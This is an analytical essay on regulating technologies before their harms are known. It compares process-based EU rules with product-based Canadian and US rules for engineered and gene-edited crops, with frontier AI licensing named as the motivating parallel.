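# Regulating technologies before their harms are known: biotechnology's record and the licensing of frontier AI

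## What it means to regulate a technology before its harms are known

Regulating a technology before its harms are known means putting legal conditions on its development, release or sale when nobody can estimate the damage it might do. Most regulation comes after harms are known. Environmental law in particular is often "stuck in catch-up mode", as Parson puts it in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. For example, governments made manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Biotechnology is the best-documented exception. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* (Eckerstorfer, Engelhard et al., 2019) compared the rules of ten jurisdictions and found that most dated from the 1980s and 1990s, when there was little or no commercial experience with engineered crops.

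Some of those governments made an organism's legal status depend on the technique that produced it, while others made it depend on the organism's properties. The results have been accumulating for more than thirty years. Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They must decide whether a developer should need a licence for a system whose possible harms nobody can yet fully list.

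### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the usual version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once those consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). His example was the car, whose makers could easily have changed the design in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city had developed around driving.

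A technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and because they appear only once people use it widely and adjust their habits to it. Control gets harder later because firms, workers and users come to have a stake in keeping the technology, and because other technologies come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) finds that the argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. It also notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late", which is a difficulty for a regulator who has to pick a date.

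Parson's counter-examples show that the dilemma is false if it means that control always comes too early or too late. Engineers cannot reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster in a complex system like civil aviation, but flying is very safe because a limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control.

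A new technology does not necessarily bring a new kind of harm. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators have understood for decades. Parson finds that control was slow and contentious where the mechanism of harm was itself new, and also where one name covered a loose group of activities with very different risks. Parson lists both genetically modified organisms and artificial intelligence as such groups. Much of the dispute over engineered crops is about whether the new technique carries only familiar harms or might do damage in ways nobody has seen.

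How easily a technology can be controlled depends on more than its age. Scientists and their funders could restrain recombinant DNA experiments (those that join genetic material from different sources) in the years around the 1975 Asilomar conference because the researchers were few, knew one another and relied heavily on public money. Scientists and funders have no such control over seed sold on the open market.

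Collingridge still thought some control was possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling describe include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and making decisions "corrigible", so that people can discover a mistake and reverse it at tolerable cost. Liebert and Schmidt object that if governments took these criteria seriously, the result could be no new technologies at all. This objection seems too pessimistic for a seed variety, which a regulator can withdraw from sale, but more reasonable for a gene that has already crossed into wild plants.

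### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A harm can be unknown in more than one way. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A poisonous seed in a locked cabinet is a hazard and hardly a risk. The economist Frank Knight, whom Stirling cites in *Keep it complex* (2010), wanted to keep the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of a century of slow responses to hazards, draws the lines in a similar way:

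- Under **risk**, the regulator can list every outcome and give each a probability.
- Under **uncertainty**, the regulator can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for the probabilities.
- Under **ignorance**, some of the outcomes are missing from the list.

The agency's main example of ignorance is the ozone hole. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were inert and seemed safer than the substances they replaced. No one noticed that they might destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere until scientists proposed a mechanism in 1974. A more careful risk assessment would not have helped, because assessors were not looking for this harm.

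A regulator can still judge whether a release is reversible without knowing what harm it will do. Chemists knew from the start that chlorofluorocarbons lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so it was possible to work out that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Some ignorance also comes from not doing the research. Scientists identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986, but research in Britain on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989. In the meantime, the government took comfort from the lack of evidence, even though nobody was looking for any.

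The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference, because policymakers almost always have some probability, however shaky, and should use the best one available. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but it is weaker for ignorance, because a chemist in 1960 could not have assigned even a shaky probability to an ozone hole that nobody had imagined.

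The distinctions matter in law because of the precautionary principle, the view that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Stronger versions require the developer to prove safety. *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical analysis of new biotechnologies, limits the principle to cases where damage could occur but knowledge of its probability is limited. It notes that French and Italian specialists speak of "prevention" instead when the probability can be calculated.

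### Four ways to change a crop

In conventional breeding, growers cross plants and keep the offspring they like, generation after generation. Mutation breeding gives them more variation to choose from by exposing seeds to radiation or to chemicals that alter DNA at random. Breeders then search the surviving plants for a useful change. Transgenic modification inserts a gene from another, usually unrelated, organism. Gene-editing tools, of which CRISPR is the best known, direct an enzyme to a chosen place in the plant's own DNA, where it cuts the strand or rewrites a single chemical letter.

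Gene editing cuts a plant's DNA at a chosen spot. The breeder can then let the cell repair the cut by itself, which leaves a small random change there, or supply a template for a small specified change, or insert a long stretch of foreign DNA, which makes the plant transgenic. According to *From Transgenesis to Genome Editing in Crop Improvement*, the simplest edits are indistinguishable from natural or induced mutations, and the plant carries no foreign DNA after further crossing and selection. Eckerstorfer and colleagues, who work for environmental agencies in Austria and Germany, are more cautious. They point out that an editing tool can also alter DNA in places the breeder did not intend, although the same is true of radiation, which has no target.

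Herbicide-tolerant crops show why the technique causes so much legal trouble. Farmers can spray a field of them to kill the weeds without killing the crop. Several common herbicides work by blocking acetolactate synthase (ALS), an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids. Weeds that are sprayed regularly have repeatedly evolved tolerance through small spontaneous changes in the ALS gene, and *Generation of Transfer-DNA-Free Base-Edited Citrus Plants* lists the positions where these changes are most widespread. Breeders have used the same kind of change in crops.

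Oilseed rape, which North Americans grow as canola, can be made herbicide-tolerant in several ways. *Development and Genetic Characterization of A Novel Herbicide (Imazethapyr) Tolerant Mutant* lists canola among the crops that breeders have made tolerant by mutation breeding. *CRISPR/Cas-mediated germplasm improvement and new strategies for crop protection* reports that researchers have also edited the plant's ALS gene at position 197, and that the edited plants survived a herbicide that attacks the enzyme this gene encodes. Position 197 is also one of the places where sprayed weeds commonly mutate on their own. The transgenic route usually targets a different herbicide, glyphosate, and adds a gene from outside the species. *The Development of Herbicide Resistance Crop Plants Using CRISPR/Cas9-Mediated Gene Editing* names the *CP4* gene, which comes from a soil bacterium, as one of the main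 ones. A breeder could equally insert a tolerant ALS gene from another plant, and then the mutation-bred, edited and transgenic crops would all resist the same spray through the same enzyme.

All three plants share some hazards. If farmers spray one herbicide year after year, tolerant weeds will spread, and the tolerance trait may cross into the crop's wild relatives, however the breeder obtained it. Other hazards depend on how the breeder produced the plant. A bacterial gene makes a protein new to the plant, which somebody has to check for toxicity and allergic reactions, and each technique has its own pattern of unintended changes. Legal systems also treat the three plants differently. *Genome Editing in Agriculture* points out that the same edited plant can face full authorisation in one country and be exempt in another.

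### Trigger, standard, burden and stage

Any regime for such a crop has to settle four matters, which public argument tends to run together.

The trigger is the fact that brings something under a rule. For the oilseed rape, it might be the presence of inserted DNA, the use of an editing enzyme, or herbicide tolerance itself. Officials applying the trigger check only whether the plant fits a definition. Any assessment of its hazards comes afterwards.

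The safety standard is the test the plant must then pass. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (National Academies, 2016) contrasts two standards in American law. A food additive must meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", whatever its benefits. A pesticide must not have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which lets the regulator accept some harm in exchange for enough benefit. Stirling notes that experts who seem to disagree about the science are sometimes answering different questions, such as "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" A weedkiller-tolerant crop could fail a strict version of the first test and still pass the second if it lets farmers stop using a more harmful weedkiller.

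Laws that require products to be safe differ in who bears the burden of proof. A new drug in the United States stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Cosmetics must also be safe by law, but they go on sale without any such review, and the Food and Drug Administration must establish that a problem exists before it can act. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) observes that when the data cannot prove either safety or danger, the law's starting presumption often decides the case. The data can almost never prove either when a harm is uncharacterised, meaning that nobody can yet estimate its form, probability or size, so the burden of proof may then matter more than the wording of the standard. Requiring developers to prove safety raises their costs, which can keep small firms and useful products out of the market,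 while a regulator that must prove danger can find only the harms it has the budget to look for.

Finally, a government can apply controls at the stage of laboratory research, field trials, sale, or use after sale. It might leave laboratory research unregulated and require a permit for the first field trial. Checks before sale can miss effects that are too rare or too slow to appear in small, short trials. The 2017 National Academies report argues that good monitoring after sale can reduce the pressure for certainty beforehand. For the oilseed rape, that would mean watching for tolerant weeds, which greenhouse tests will not reveal.

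The distinction between "process" and "product" concerns only the trigger for regulation. In all ten jurisdictions that Eckerstorfer and colleagues studied, risk assessors examined the finished organism and its traits and also considered how the developer had made it. They conclude that the two words should describe only triggers. The distinction between "precautionary" and "permissive" concerns the standard and the burden of proof. The two distinctions can combine in any way. One country could bring every gene-edited plant under its rules but require only a notification, while another could regulate all herbicide-tolerant plants, whatever the technique, and require years of trials. Even *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, a polemic for product-based rules, says such rules can be as strict or lenient as lawmakers choose.

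The two questions get confused partly because the literature mixes them. Political scientist Robert Paarlberg's well-known scheme, which the National Academies reproduced in 2016, grades countries from promotional to preventive, but it defines a "precautionary" biosafety policy partly by its attention to the novelty of the genetic-engineering process, so its measure of strictness includes the trigger. The two questions are still connected. Someone who worries about harms that nobody has thought of has a reason to prefer a process trigger, because the technique is the one thing everybody knows before testing starts. And where the requirements behind the trigger are heavy, whether it applies to a crop can decide that crop's commercial future.

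This dispute has produced three positions. Supporters of regulating the process, an approach broadly associated with European law, hold that a technique without a long safety record deserves scrutiny whatever it produces. Supporters of regulating the product, as Canada clearly does and the United States does less consistently, reply that a plant does harm through its traits and that identical plants should face identical rules. The third position is to adopt provisional rules and change them as evidence arrives. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* comes close to this position. It accepts that early caution may have been justified but argues that 25 years of experience now favour product-based rules. Provisional rules work only if somebody has both the duty and the power to revise them, and by Collingridge's reasoning, firms and officials who have adapted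 to the rules will have an interest in keeping them by the time they need revising.

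## The case for regulating the process: the European Union

The European Union has regulated engineered organisms by technique since 1990. Defenders of this approach argue that nobody in 1990 could say which engineered organisms would prove dangerous, and that a mistake with a living thing may be impossible to reverse. They need not believe that genetic engineering is especially dangerous. The EU's main law on the subject, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), is based on the same concern. Its preamble warns that released organisms may reproduce and cross borders, with effects that "may be irreversible".

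### The argument for a process trigger

The European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER) opposes exempting gene editing because a new technique can change an organism in ways its makers did not intend. *Products of new GM techniques should be strictly regulated as GMOs*, an ENSSER statement signed by 60 scientists, argues that editing methods do not control these unintended consequences. Eckerstorfer and colleagues give the example of *mlo* genes, which help a fungus infect a crop. Breeders can disable these genes to make the crop resist fungal disease, but the genes also have other functions in the plant, so even a perfectly accurate edit can have side effects.

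The law also needs a definition before the first application arrives. A rule based on properties requires a list of the properties that matter, and regulators have often learned what belongs on that list from the damage products caused. According to Weltagrarbericht's *North America and Europe (NAE) Report*, people thought it desirable for an insecticide to persist in the environment until evidence built up, in the 1960s and 1970s, that organochlorine insecticides were harming wildlife. Regulators started refusing chemicals for being too persistent only after that. A list of worrying properties drawn up in 1955 would probably have left persistence out. A rule covering every new synthetic insecticide would at least have sent these chemicals to an assessor, although the assessor might not have known to look for the problem either.

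A process trigger is also supposed to be easy to verify. A developer knows whether it inserted DNA into a plant, but the developer and the regulator can argue for months about whether a trait is new or risky. The plant scientist Alan McHughen, a leading critic of process triggers, accepts in *A critical assessment of regulatory triggers for products of biotechnology* (2016) that lawyers and companies both like a clear dividing line, and that gene insertion seemed to offer one in the 1980s.

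Finally, some people object to engineered crops for reasons that toxicity tests cannot settle. They may think it wrong to move genes between species, or dislike what patented seed does to small farms. Many of these objections concern the technique itself and would apply even to a harmless plant. The 2001 directive makes some allowance for them. Member states may take ethical aspects into account, and the Commission, the EU's executive, is supposed to report every three years on the social and economic advantages and disadvantages of authorised organisms.

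### The rules from 1990 to 2003

The Commission proposed the first version of the rules in 1988. According to Inf'OGM (2018), a French organisation that follows the politics of engineered crops, that draft already exempted techniques with a safety record. The law that followed, Directive 90/220, required consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism (GMO), whether in a field trial or for sale.

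According to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006), a company seeking consent to sell a product applied to one member state, whose authorities made a first assessment. Any other member state could object. If the governments could not settle the matter, the Commission asked a scientific committee for a further assessment and put a draft decision to a committee of national representatives. If the representatives failed to reach a qualified majority, the draft went to the Council of ministers. If the ministers could not agree within three months, the Commission could approve the product itself. Even then, the first member state had to give written consent. The procedure as a whole had no time limit.

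Directive 2001/18 replaced this law in October 2002 and kept its trigger. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Annexes list techniques that count as genetic modification, such as inserting recombinant DNA, and others that do not, such as in vitro fertilisation. A separate annex exempts organisms produced by "mutagenesis", a general word for causing mutations. The preamble bases exemptions on a technique's conventional use in a number of applications and its "long safety record".

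The developer of any organism that meets the definition and is not exempt must carry out an environmental risk assessment. The authorities should consent only once they are satisfied that the release will be safe, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Releases are meant to go "step by step" from containment to small trials and then to larger ones, with each step depending on the results of the one before. Developers must also monitor the product after sale for unforeseen effects. The directive also regulates a particular property, since it required governments to phase out antibiotic-resistance genes that might cause harm, by the end of 2004 in products on the market.

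Regulation 1829/2003 then created a separate route for food and feed. A company still files its application through a member state, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risk for the whole EU. The regulation also extended labelling to ingredients made from engineered plants, including refined oil and sugar that contain no detectable DNA. McHughen finds this absurd because no laboratory can check such a label. The EU relies instead on a paper trail, in which each company in the supply chain tells the next what it is selling. McHughen's objection about cheese is stronger. Much cheese contains an enzyme from engineered microbes but needs no GMO label, because the law treats the enzyme as a processing aid.

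### One application from dossier to renewal

Bayer's oilseed rape MON 94100 tolerates the weedkiller dicamba. *Testbiotech comment on EFSA’s assessment of genetically engineered oilseed rape MON 94100* (Then and Bauer-Panskus, 2022) explains that the plant makes an added enzyme that breaks dicamba down into 3,6-dichlorosalicylic acid and formaldehyde. The inserted DNA includes sequences from two viruses, two other plant species and bacteria, so the EU's trigger for regulation clearly applied.

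On 29 October 2020, Bayer applied to import the oilseed rape for food and feed, but not to grow it in Europe. Such an application describes the inserted DNA, compares the plant with a conventional one, reports safety studies and supplies a method for detecting the product. EFSA's expert panel adopted a favourable opinion on 20 June 2022, which Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2022) published as *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape MON 94100*. Then and Bauer-Panskus, who work for a German group critical of genetic engineering, objected to the assessment, beginning with its review of the scientific literature.

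The Commission then put a draft authorisation to the member states. Their standing committee delivered no opinion, meaning there was no qualified majority for or against. The European Commission records that an appeal committee also delivered no opinion. The Commission therefore decided alone, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/416* (2023) authorised the product on 22 February 2023, about two years and four months after Bayer applied. Three weeks later the Parliament objected by 440 votes to 170, with 19 abstentions, in its non-binding *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision* (2023).

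An authorisation of this kind lasts ten years. The oilseed rape has its own identifier, and food made from it needs a label. Bayer also has to follow the *Environmental monitoring plan for genetically modified oilseed rape MON 94100*. Because nobody may grow the crop in the EU, it would most likely reach European soil as seed spilled during transport.

MON 88302, an older Bayer oilseed rape, tolerates glyphosate, like the transgenic rape described earlier. The Commission authorised it in April 2015, and Bayer applied for renewal in February 2024. According to the European Commission, EFSA gave another favourable opinion in May 2025. The regime therefore makes officials review a product again, although ten years is rather late if something has gone wrong. In an emergency, the safeguard clause lets a government restrict a product when new evidence suggests a danger.

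This history supports the claim that the regime examines products carefully, but gives less support to the claim that it lets citizens decide. Wüger reported in 2006 that the Commission alone had made every approval since 2003 because ministers could not agree, and it approved MON 94100 the same way nearly two decades later. The elected parliament voted against the product by a wide margin, but this did not change the outcome. Citizens did get a label, which lets each shopper decide whether to buy the product.

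### The halt in approvals and the WTO case

The EU approved no new GMOs for more than five years after October 1998, when it granted the last approval under the old rules. In June 1999, while ministers were agreeing on a revision of Directive 90/220, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had full rules on labelling and traceability. No law ordered a halt, but Wüger describes how member states repeatedly asked applicants for more information, and how national authorities withheld final consent from some products that had passed every earlier stage. Approvals resumed in 2004, once the new rules were in place.

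The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. They relied mainly on its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). The agreement requires governments to base protective measures on a risk assessment and complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The EU denied that it had any moratorium.

The panel reported in September 2006. According to the WTO's (2006) summary, it found that a de facto moratorium had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was established, and had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. It rejected the complainants' other claims about the moratorium, including the claim that the EU needed a risk assessment to justify it. Before the ruling, Wüger had explained that the panel could avoid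 judging the science if it treated the moratorium as a slow procedure and addressed only the delay. Treating it as a protective measure in its own right would require the panel to ask whether the science justified it, and so to enter the argument over whether GMOs were safe.

The EU lost more heavily on national bans. Six member states had used the safeguard clause to ban products that the EU had already approved, and the EU's own scientific committees had found no justification for any of the bans. The EU defended them as temporary precautions, which the SPS Agreement allows when the evidence is insufficient. The panel ruled against all of them because none was based on an adequate risk assessment.

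McHughen describes the ruling as a finding that the EU could not justify its halt scientifically. That is accurate for the national bans, but the panel condemned the general halt for delay. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* lists the questions that the dispute did not address, including whether biotech products are safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones, and whether the EU may require approval for them at all. The ruling therefore left the process trigger in place. The halt came from the approval procedure, in which several governments could each hold up a product, and a product-based law with the same procedure could have stalled in the same way. The trigger did determine which crops were held up, since a mutation-bred plant with the same trait did not have to go through the procedure.

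The dispute continued at a WTO meeting in December 2010, where the EU pointed to 34 authorisations since the panel began and the United States complained that there had been none since August (WTO 2010).

The national bans also exposed a weakness in the regime. A government whose voters disliked engineered crops had to argue that the crops were dangerous, because the safeguard clause recognised no other ground. Directive 2015/412 changed this in 2015 by allowing a member state to ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without disputing EFSA's safety findings. More than half of the member states used the new power that year for all or part of their territory. This is the best example of the regime doing what its defenders say it should, which is to let people refuse a technique on grounds other than safety. But the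 directive covers only cultivation, so it would not have helped a government that wanted to keep out imports of MON 94100.

### The 2018 judgment on gene editing

In 2015 a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and eight associations asked France's highest administrative court to end the exemption for mutagenesis in French law. They also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by mutagenesis. One of their main fears was that the tolerance gene would spread to weeds and farmers would then spray more herbicides, and more kinds of them. They also raised the possibility of unintended mutations. The government replied that the risks came from the way farmers grew the crop, and that the new editing methods produced mutations much like spontaneous ones. The French court asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

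In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), case C-528/16, the European Court of Justice first held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs. It reasoned that radiation, chemicals and editing tools alter DNA in ways that do not occur naturally, and that the directive itself classes mutagenesis as a technique of "genetic modification" before exempting it. The Court then had to decide how far the exemption went, since the annex contains only the word "mutagenesis". It read the exemption narrowly because it was an exception to a protective rule and because the preamble refers to a long safety record.

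The judges also reasoned that the risks of gene editing "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenic plants, because editing can achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and can produce new varieties much faster and in much larger quantities than random mutation. Exempting it without distinction would therefore fail to respect the precautionary principle. They concluded that the exemption does not cover methods that appeared, or were mostly developed, after the directive was adopted in 2001.

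The Court had not examined whether edited or transgenic plants had harmed anyone. It compared one possible risk with another, which is weak support for a scientific conclusion, although a precautionary law can apply without one. The argument about speed is stronger than it may look, because a faster technique gives rare mistakes more chances to happen and leaves people less time to notice them. The legal reasoning was also open to dispute. Inf'OGM reports that the Court's Advocate General, who advises it, saw no link between the exemption and the preamble's words about safety records.

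The judgment divides the three herbicide-tolerant oilseed rapes oddly. The mutation-bred plant is legally a GMO, but it is exempt from GMO assessment and labelling if the breeder used one of the older methods. The Court held that member states may still impose their own rules on it. A gene-edited plant with the same change in its ALS gene must go through the same full process as the transgenic plant, MON 94100, which was already covered before the judgment. The judgment also overrode how some national authorities had interpreted the law. Eckerstorfer and colleagues report that before 2018 these authorities took the definition of a GMO to refer to the finished plant, and applied that reading to herbicide-resistant rape edited with short synthetic strands of DNA.

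The plaintiffs had instead asked for GMO rules to cover every herbicide-tolerant plant obtained by mutagenesis, whatever the method, which comes close to regulating the trait. European Coordination Via Campesina, a federation of small farmers' groups, nevertheless called the outcome "a historic victory for peasants and citizens of the EU" in its statement *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018). Much of the scientific establishment disagreed. The editorial *Plant Genome Editing* quotes a joint statement by German science academies and the German Research Foundation that potential risks "can only emanate from the modified traits of the organism".

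### How the Cartagena Protocol spread the approach

The process trigger reached many other countries through the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity that came into force in 2003. It applies to "living modified organisms", which it defines partly by the use of modern biotechnology. An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of such an organism for planting, and the importer may refuse it even if the science is uncertain. The rules are lighter for organisms meant for food, feed or processing, such as grain. A country that approves one for these uses reports its decision to a shared database, as the EU did for MON 94100.

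A government that joins the treaty needs a national law that recognises living modified organisms, and the simplest way to get one is to adopt a definition similar to the treaty's. Eckerstorfer and colleagues counted 171 parties to the treaty. They classed eight of the ten jurisdictions they examined as mainly process-based, and noted that South Africa's law also drew on the EU framework of 1990. Brazil changed its law in 2005 to fit the treaty. Argentina has not joined, but its definition is very similar. The United States and Canada have not joined either, although their exporters still face the treaty's rules when they sell to countries that have.

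The EU's example probably also influenced other countries. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the EU's halt in approvals had contributed to trade restrictions in developing countries. Many governments adopted the definition because a treaty or an important export market gave them reason to, so its spread is weak evidence that technique is a good guide to risk.

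### Does the technique predict the risk?

McHughen argues that it does not. Both ordinary crossing and genetic engineering have put *Xa21*, a rice gene for disease resistance, into commercial varieties. The resulting plants are essentially identical, but only the engineered one faces a GMO assessment. Purple loosestrife, a garden plant that people brought to North America, has become a serious invasive weed there. A rule triggered by the breeding process would not have covered it, because nobody had used any breeding technique on it. McHughen also disputes the idea that moving genes between species is unnatural, since all cultivated sweet potatoes carry bacterial genes that a soil microbe inserted thousands of years ago.

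The defenders have a reasonable answer to most of this. The trigger only decides which plants get an assessment, and McHughen agrees that the EU's assessment is "detailed, rigorous and scientifically sound". Eckerstorfer and colleagues see technique as an indirect sign that knowledge is limited, because genetic engineering allows a wider range of changes than older breeding and there is less experience of how the results behave in the environment. Purple loosestrife shows that countries also need rules on invasive plants, but they can have these without dropping their rules on GMOs. The rice is a harder case for the defenders. An assessor can learn a good deal about the engineered plant from its conventionally bred twin, so it is hard to use limited knowledge as a reason for fully assessing only the engineered one.

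McHughen is also right about verification. The trigger is easy to verify for the transgenic crops that the EU had in mind in 1990, because they contain a foreign sequence that a laboratory can look for. It is much harder to verify for the gene-edited crops that the EU brought under the same law in 2018. A small edit to the ALS gene may be identical to a mutation that arose by chance, so an inspector with only the seed cannot tell whether the breeder broke the law. Enforcement then depends on the breeder's records and honesty.

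McHughen also argues that if genetic engineering were dangerous in itself, for example because it made genomes unstable, the danger should appear repeatedly in engineered bacteria, plants and animals. Regulators could then study the technique directly instead of assessing every product from scratch. Defenders of regulating the process can reply that unintended changes differ from one plant to the next, so a clean result for one does not clear another. That is true of any single result, but hundreds of clean results would still be evidence about the technique. Defenders of strict rules for gene editing say that such a record does not yet exist for editing. In August 2026, ENSSER's *Slovak Academy of Science support of NGT Regulation is not aligned* still described CRISPR-based editing techniques as comparatively "in their infancy".

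The argument from ignorance is therefore strongest when a technique is new, and it should weaken as experience accumulates. The EU accepted this when it exempted older methods because of their safety record. But it never specified how many years or products such a record requires, and it set up no procedure for extending the exemption to newer techniques. To loosen the rules for some edited plants, the EU had to pass new legislation in 2026, which the European Commission says will apply only from July 2028.

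## The case for regulating the product: Canada and the United States

The other approach is to regulate an organism by its traits and uses. Supporters argue that a plant can do harm only through its properties, such as a toxin in its seed or an ability to survive outside the field, so the law should treat plants with the same properties and uses alike. Knowing how a breeder made a plant may help an assessor decide what to test for, but it is a poor way to decide which plants need testing.

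On this view, a process trigger fails to cover dangerous plants from conventional breeding, such as the Lenape potato, which American breeders released in 1967 and withdrew in 1970 because its levels of natural toxins were too high. It also covers plants that hardly anyone would worry about. In October 2026, ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Genetically Engineered Marigold With Red Flowers* (2026) reported that US officials had deregulated a marigold engineered to have red petals. A nursery that produced a red marigold by crossing would not have needed a regulatory decision.

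Miller (2019), a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the argument most combatively in *Tales of Woe*. He traces the mistake to the safety guidelines that the National Institutes of Health wrote for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Researchers needed approval to release a recombinant organism, or even to grow one in a sealed tank of more than ten litres. No such blanket restriction applied to organisms altered with radiation or chemicals, even almost identical ones.

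### The reports of 1987 and 1989

Supporters of product-based rules usually cite two American reports, both written before engineered crops went on sale. The National Academy of Sciences published the first in 1987. As Miller quotes it, the academy found "no evidence that unique hazards exist" in recombinant DNA techniques or in moving genes between unrelated organisms. It judged the risks of releasing engineered organisms to be "the same in kind" as those of releasing other organisms. It therefore advised regulators to assess the organism and the environment it would enter, regardless of how the organism was made.

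The National Research Council, the academy's operating arm, went further in 1989, concluding in *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* that engineered crops should pose the same risks as conventionally bred crops with similar traits. When breeders cross two plants, they transfer an unknown number of genes along with the one they want. With recombinant DNA they can insert a known sequence, so they should be better able to predict the result.

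The 1989 report also suggested that regulators decide which field trials need close attention by asking how familiar scientists are with the plant, the trait and the environment, whether they can confine the plant, and what it would do if it escaped. This approach partly answers the strongest argument for a process trigger, which is that nobody can list every dangerous property in advance. A product-based rule does not need a complete list if it covers any trait that is unfamiliar in that crop.

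The two reports give good reasons to doubt that genetic engineering is dangerous in itself, but they prove less than their supporters suggest. Risks of the same kind can still differ in size or frequency. A technique that makes unusual traits much easier to produce may lead to more risky plants, even though none of the risks is new. Knowing the inserted sequence exactly also does not reveal everything it will do in the plant, as the side effects of disabling *mlo* genes show. And when the reports were written, there was no commercial record to draw on.

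### Canada's plants with novel traits

Canada's Seeds Regulations apply to a "plant with a novel trait", meaning one whose trait is new to the cultivated populations of its species in Canada and could affect the environment. The rules apply equally to plants produced by gene editing, transgenic modification and conventional breeding. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Not to Deregulate GMOs*, which argues for product-based rules, calls this one of the most product-based systems in the world.

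A developer compares the new plant with varieties of the same species that Canadian farmers already grow. If the plant has no novel trait, it doesn't need an environmental assessment. Developers normally judge this themselves, although they can ask the Canadian Food Inspection Agency for its opinion.

If the trait is novel, the developer needs the agency's permission even for a field trial, and the agency sets conditions to keep the plant and its pollen contained. Before farmers can grow the plant freely, the developer must submit data for a full assessment. Officials examine its molecular characteristics and consider whether it could:

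- become a weed or invade natural habitats
- become a plant pest
- pass its genes to wild relatives
- harm species other than the ones it is meant to affect
- reduce biodiversity.

Food and animal feed have their own approvals. Health Canada handles food and the inspection agency handles feed. Each approval has a separate test of novelty, so a plant can be novel for one purpose but not for another.

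The rule can cover conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops because tolerance affects a farm in the same way however it was produced. For example, seed that falls at harvest may sprout the next year as a weed that the usual spray no longer kills. In 1995 Canadian officials assessed a canola that breeders had made tolerant to imidazolinone herbicides by using a mutation-causing chemical. They also assessed transgenic herbicide-tolerant canolas that year.

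Canada's rule is stricter here than the EU's, which exempts the older mutation methods. By the time of the 2018 case, Canada had for two decades been doing roughly what the French farmers' union wanted, although opponents of genetic engineering usually regard systems like Canada's as lax.

The main weakness is that "novel" is hard to define. Herbicide tolerance is an easy case because a plant either survives the spray or dies, but most traits vary by degree. A wheat that needs slightly less water than existing varieties has more of an old trait, but a large enough improvement might let it grow where wheat could not grow before. There is no natural line between the two, so a breeder may be unsure for years whether a plant will need assessment.

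Novelty is also an imperfect guide to danger. A trait can be new to Canada even if farmers abroad have grown it safely for decades, and a familiar trait can cause trouble once farmers use it on a much larger area. Novelty is better understood as a sign that people lack experience, and defenders of the EU's trigger say the same about technique. Novelty has the advantage of applying to the particular plant, so an engineered crop with a familiar trait does not count as unknown merely because it was engineered.

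Canada has tried to make the boundary clearer. Health Canada issued new guidance on food in 2022, and the inspection agency issued guidance on environmental release in 2023. Both treat gene editing like any other form of breeding, so whether an edited plant needs assessment depends on its characteristics. Health Canada's guidance lists changes that make a food novel, such as raising the level of a known toxin or allergen, or substantially altering the food's nutritional value.

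The list also includes foreign DNA in the finished plant. This is technically a property of the product, but it mainly shows how the breeder made the plant and is very little help in judging whether the food could hurt anyone. Even the leading example of a product-based system has therefore kept something close to a process trigger for transgenic food, perhaps because it is much easier to apply than the rest of the list.

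### The US Coordinated Framework

The United States adopted the same principle in 1986, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided oversight among three agencies under existing statutes rather than a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate products for their characteristics and potential risks rather than for the process used to make them.

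The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) protects plant health, mainly through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that plants are engineered to produce. A herbicide's manufacturer needs EPA approval to sell it for use on a herbicide-tolerant crop, and the EPA limits how much residue can remain in food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of food and feed.

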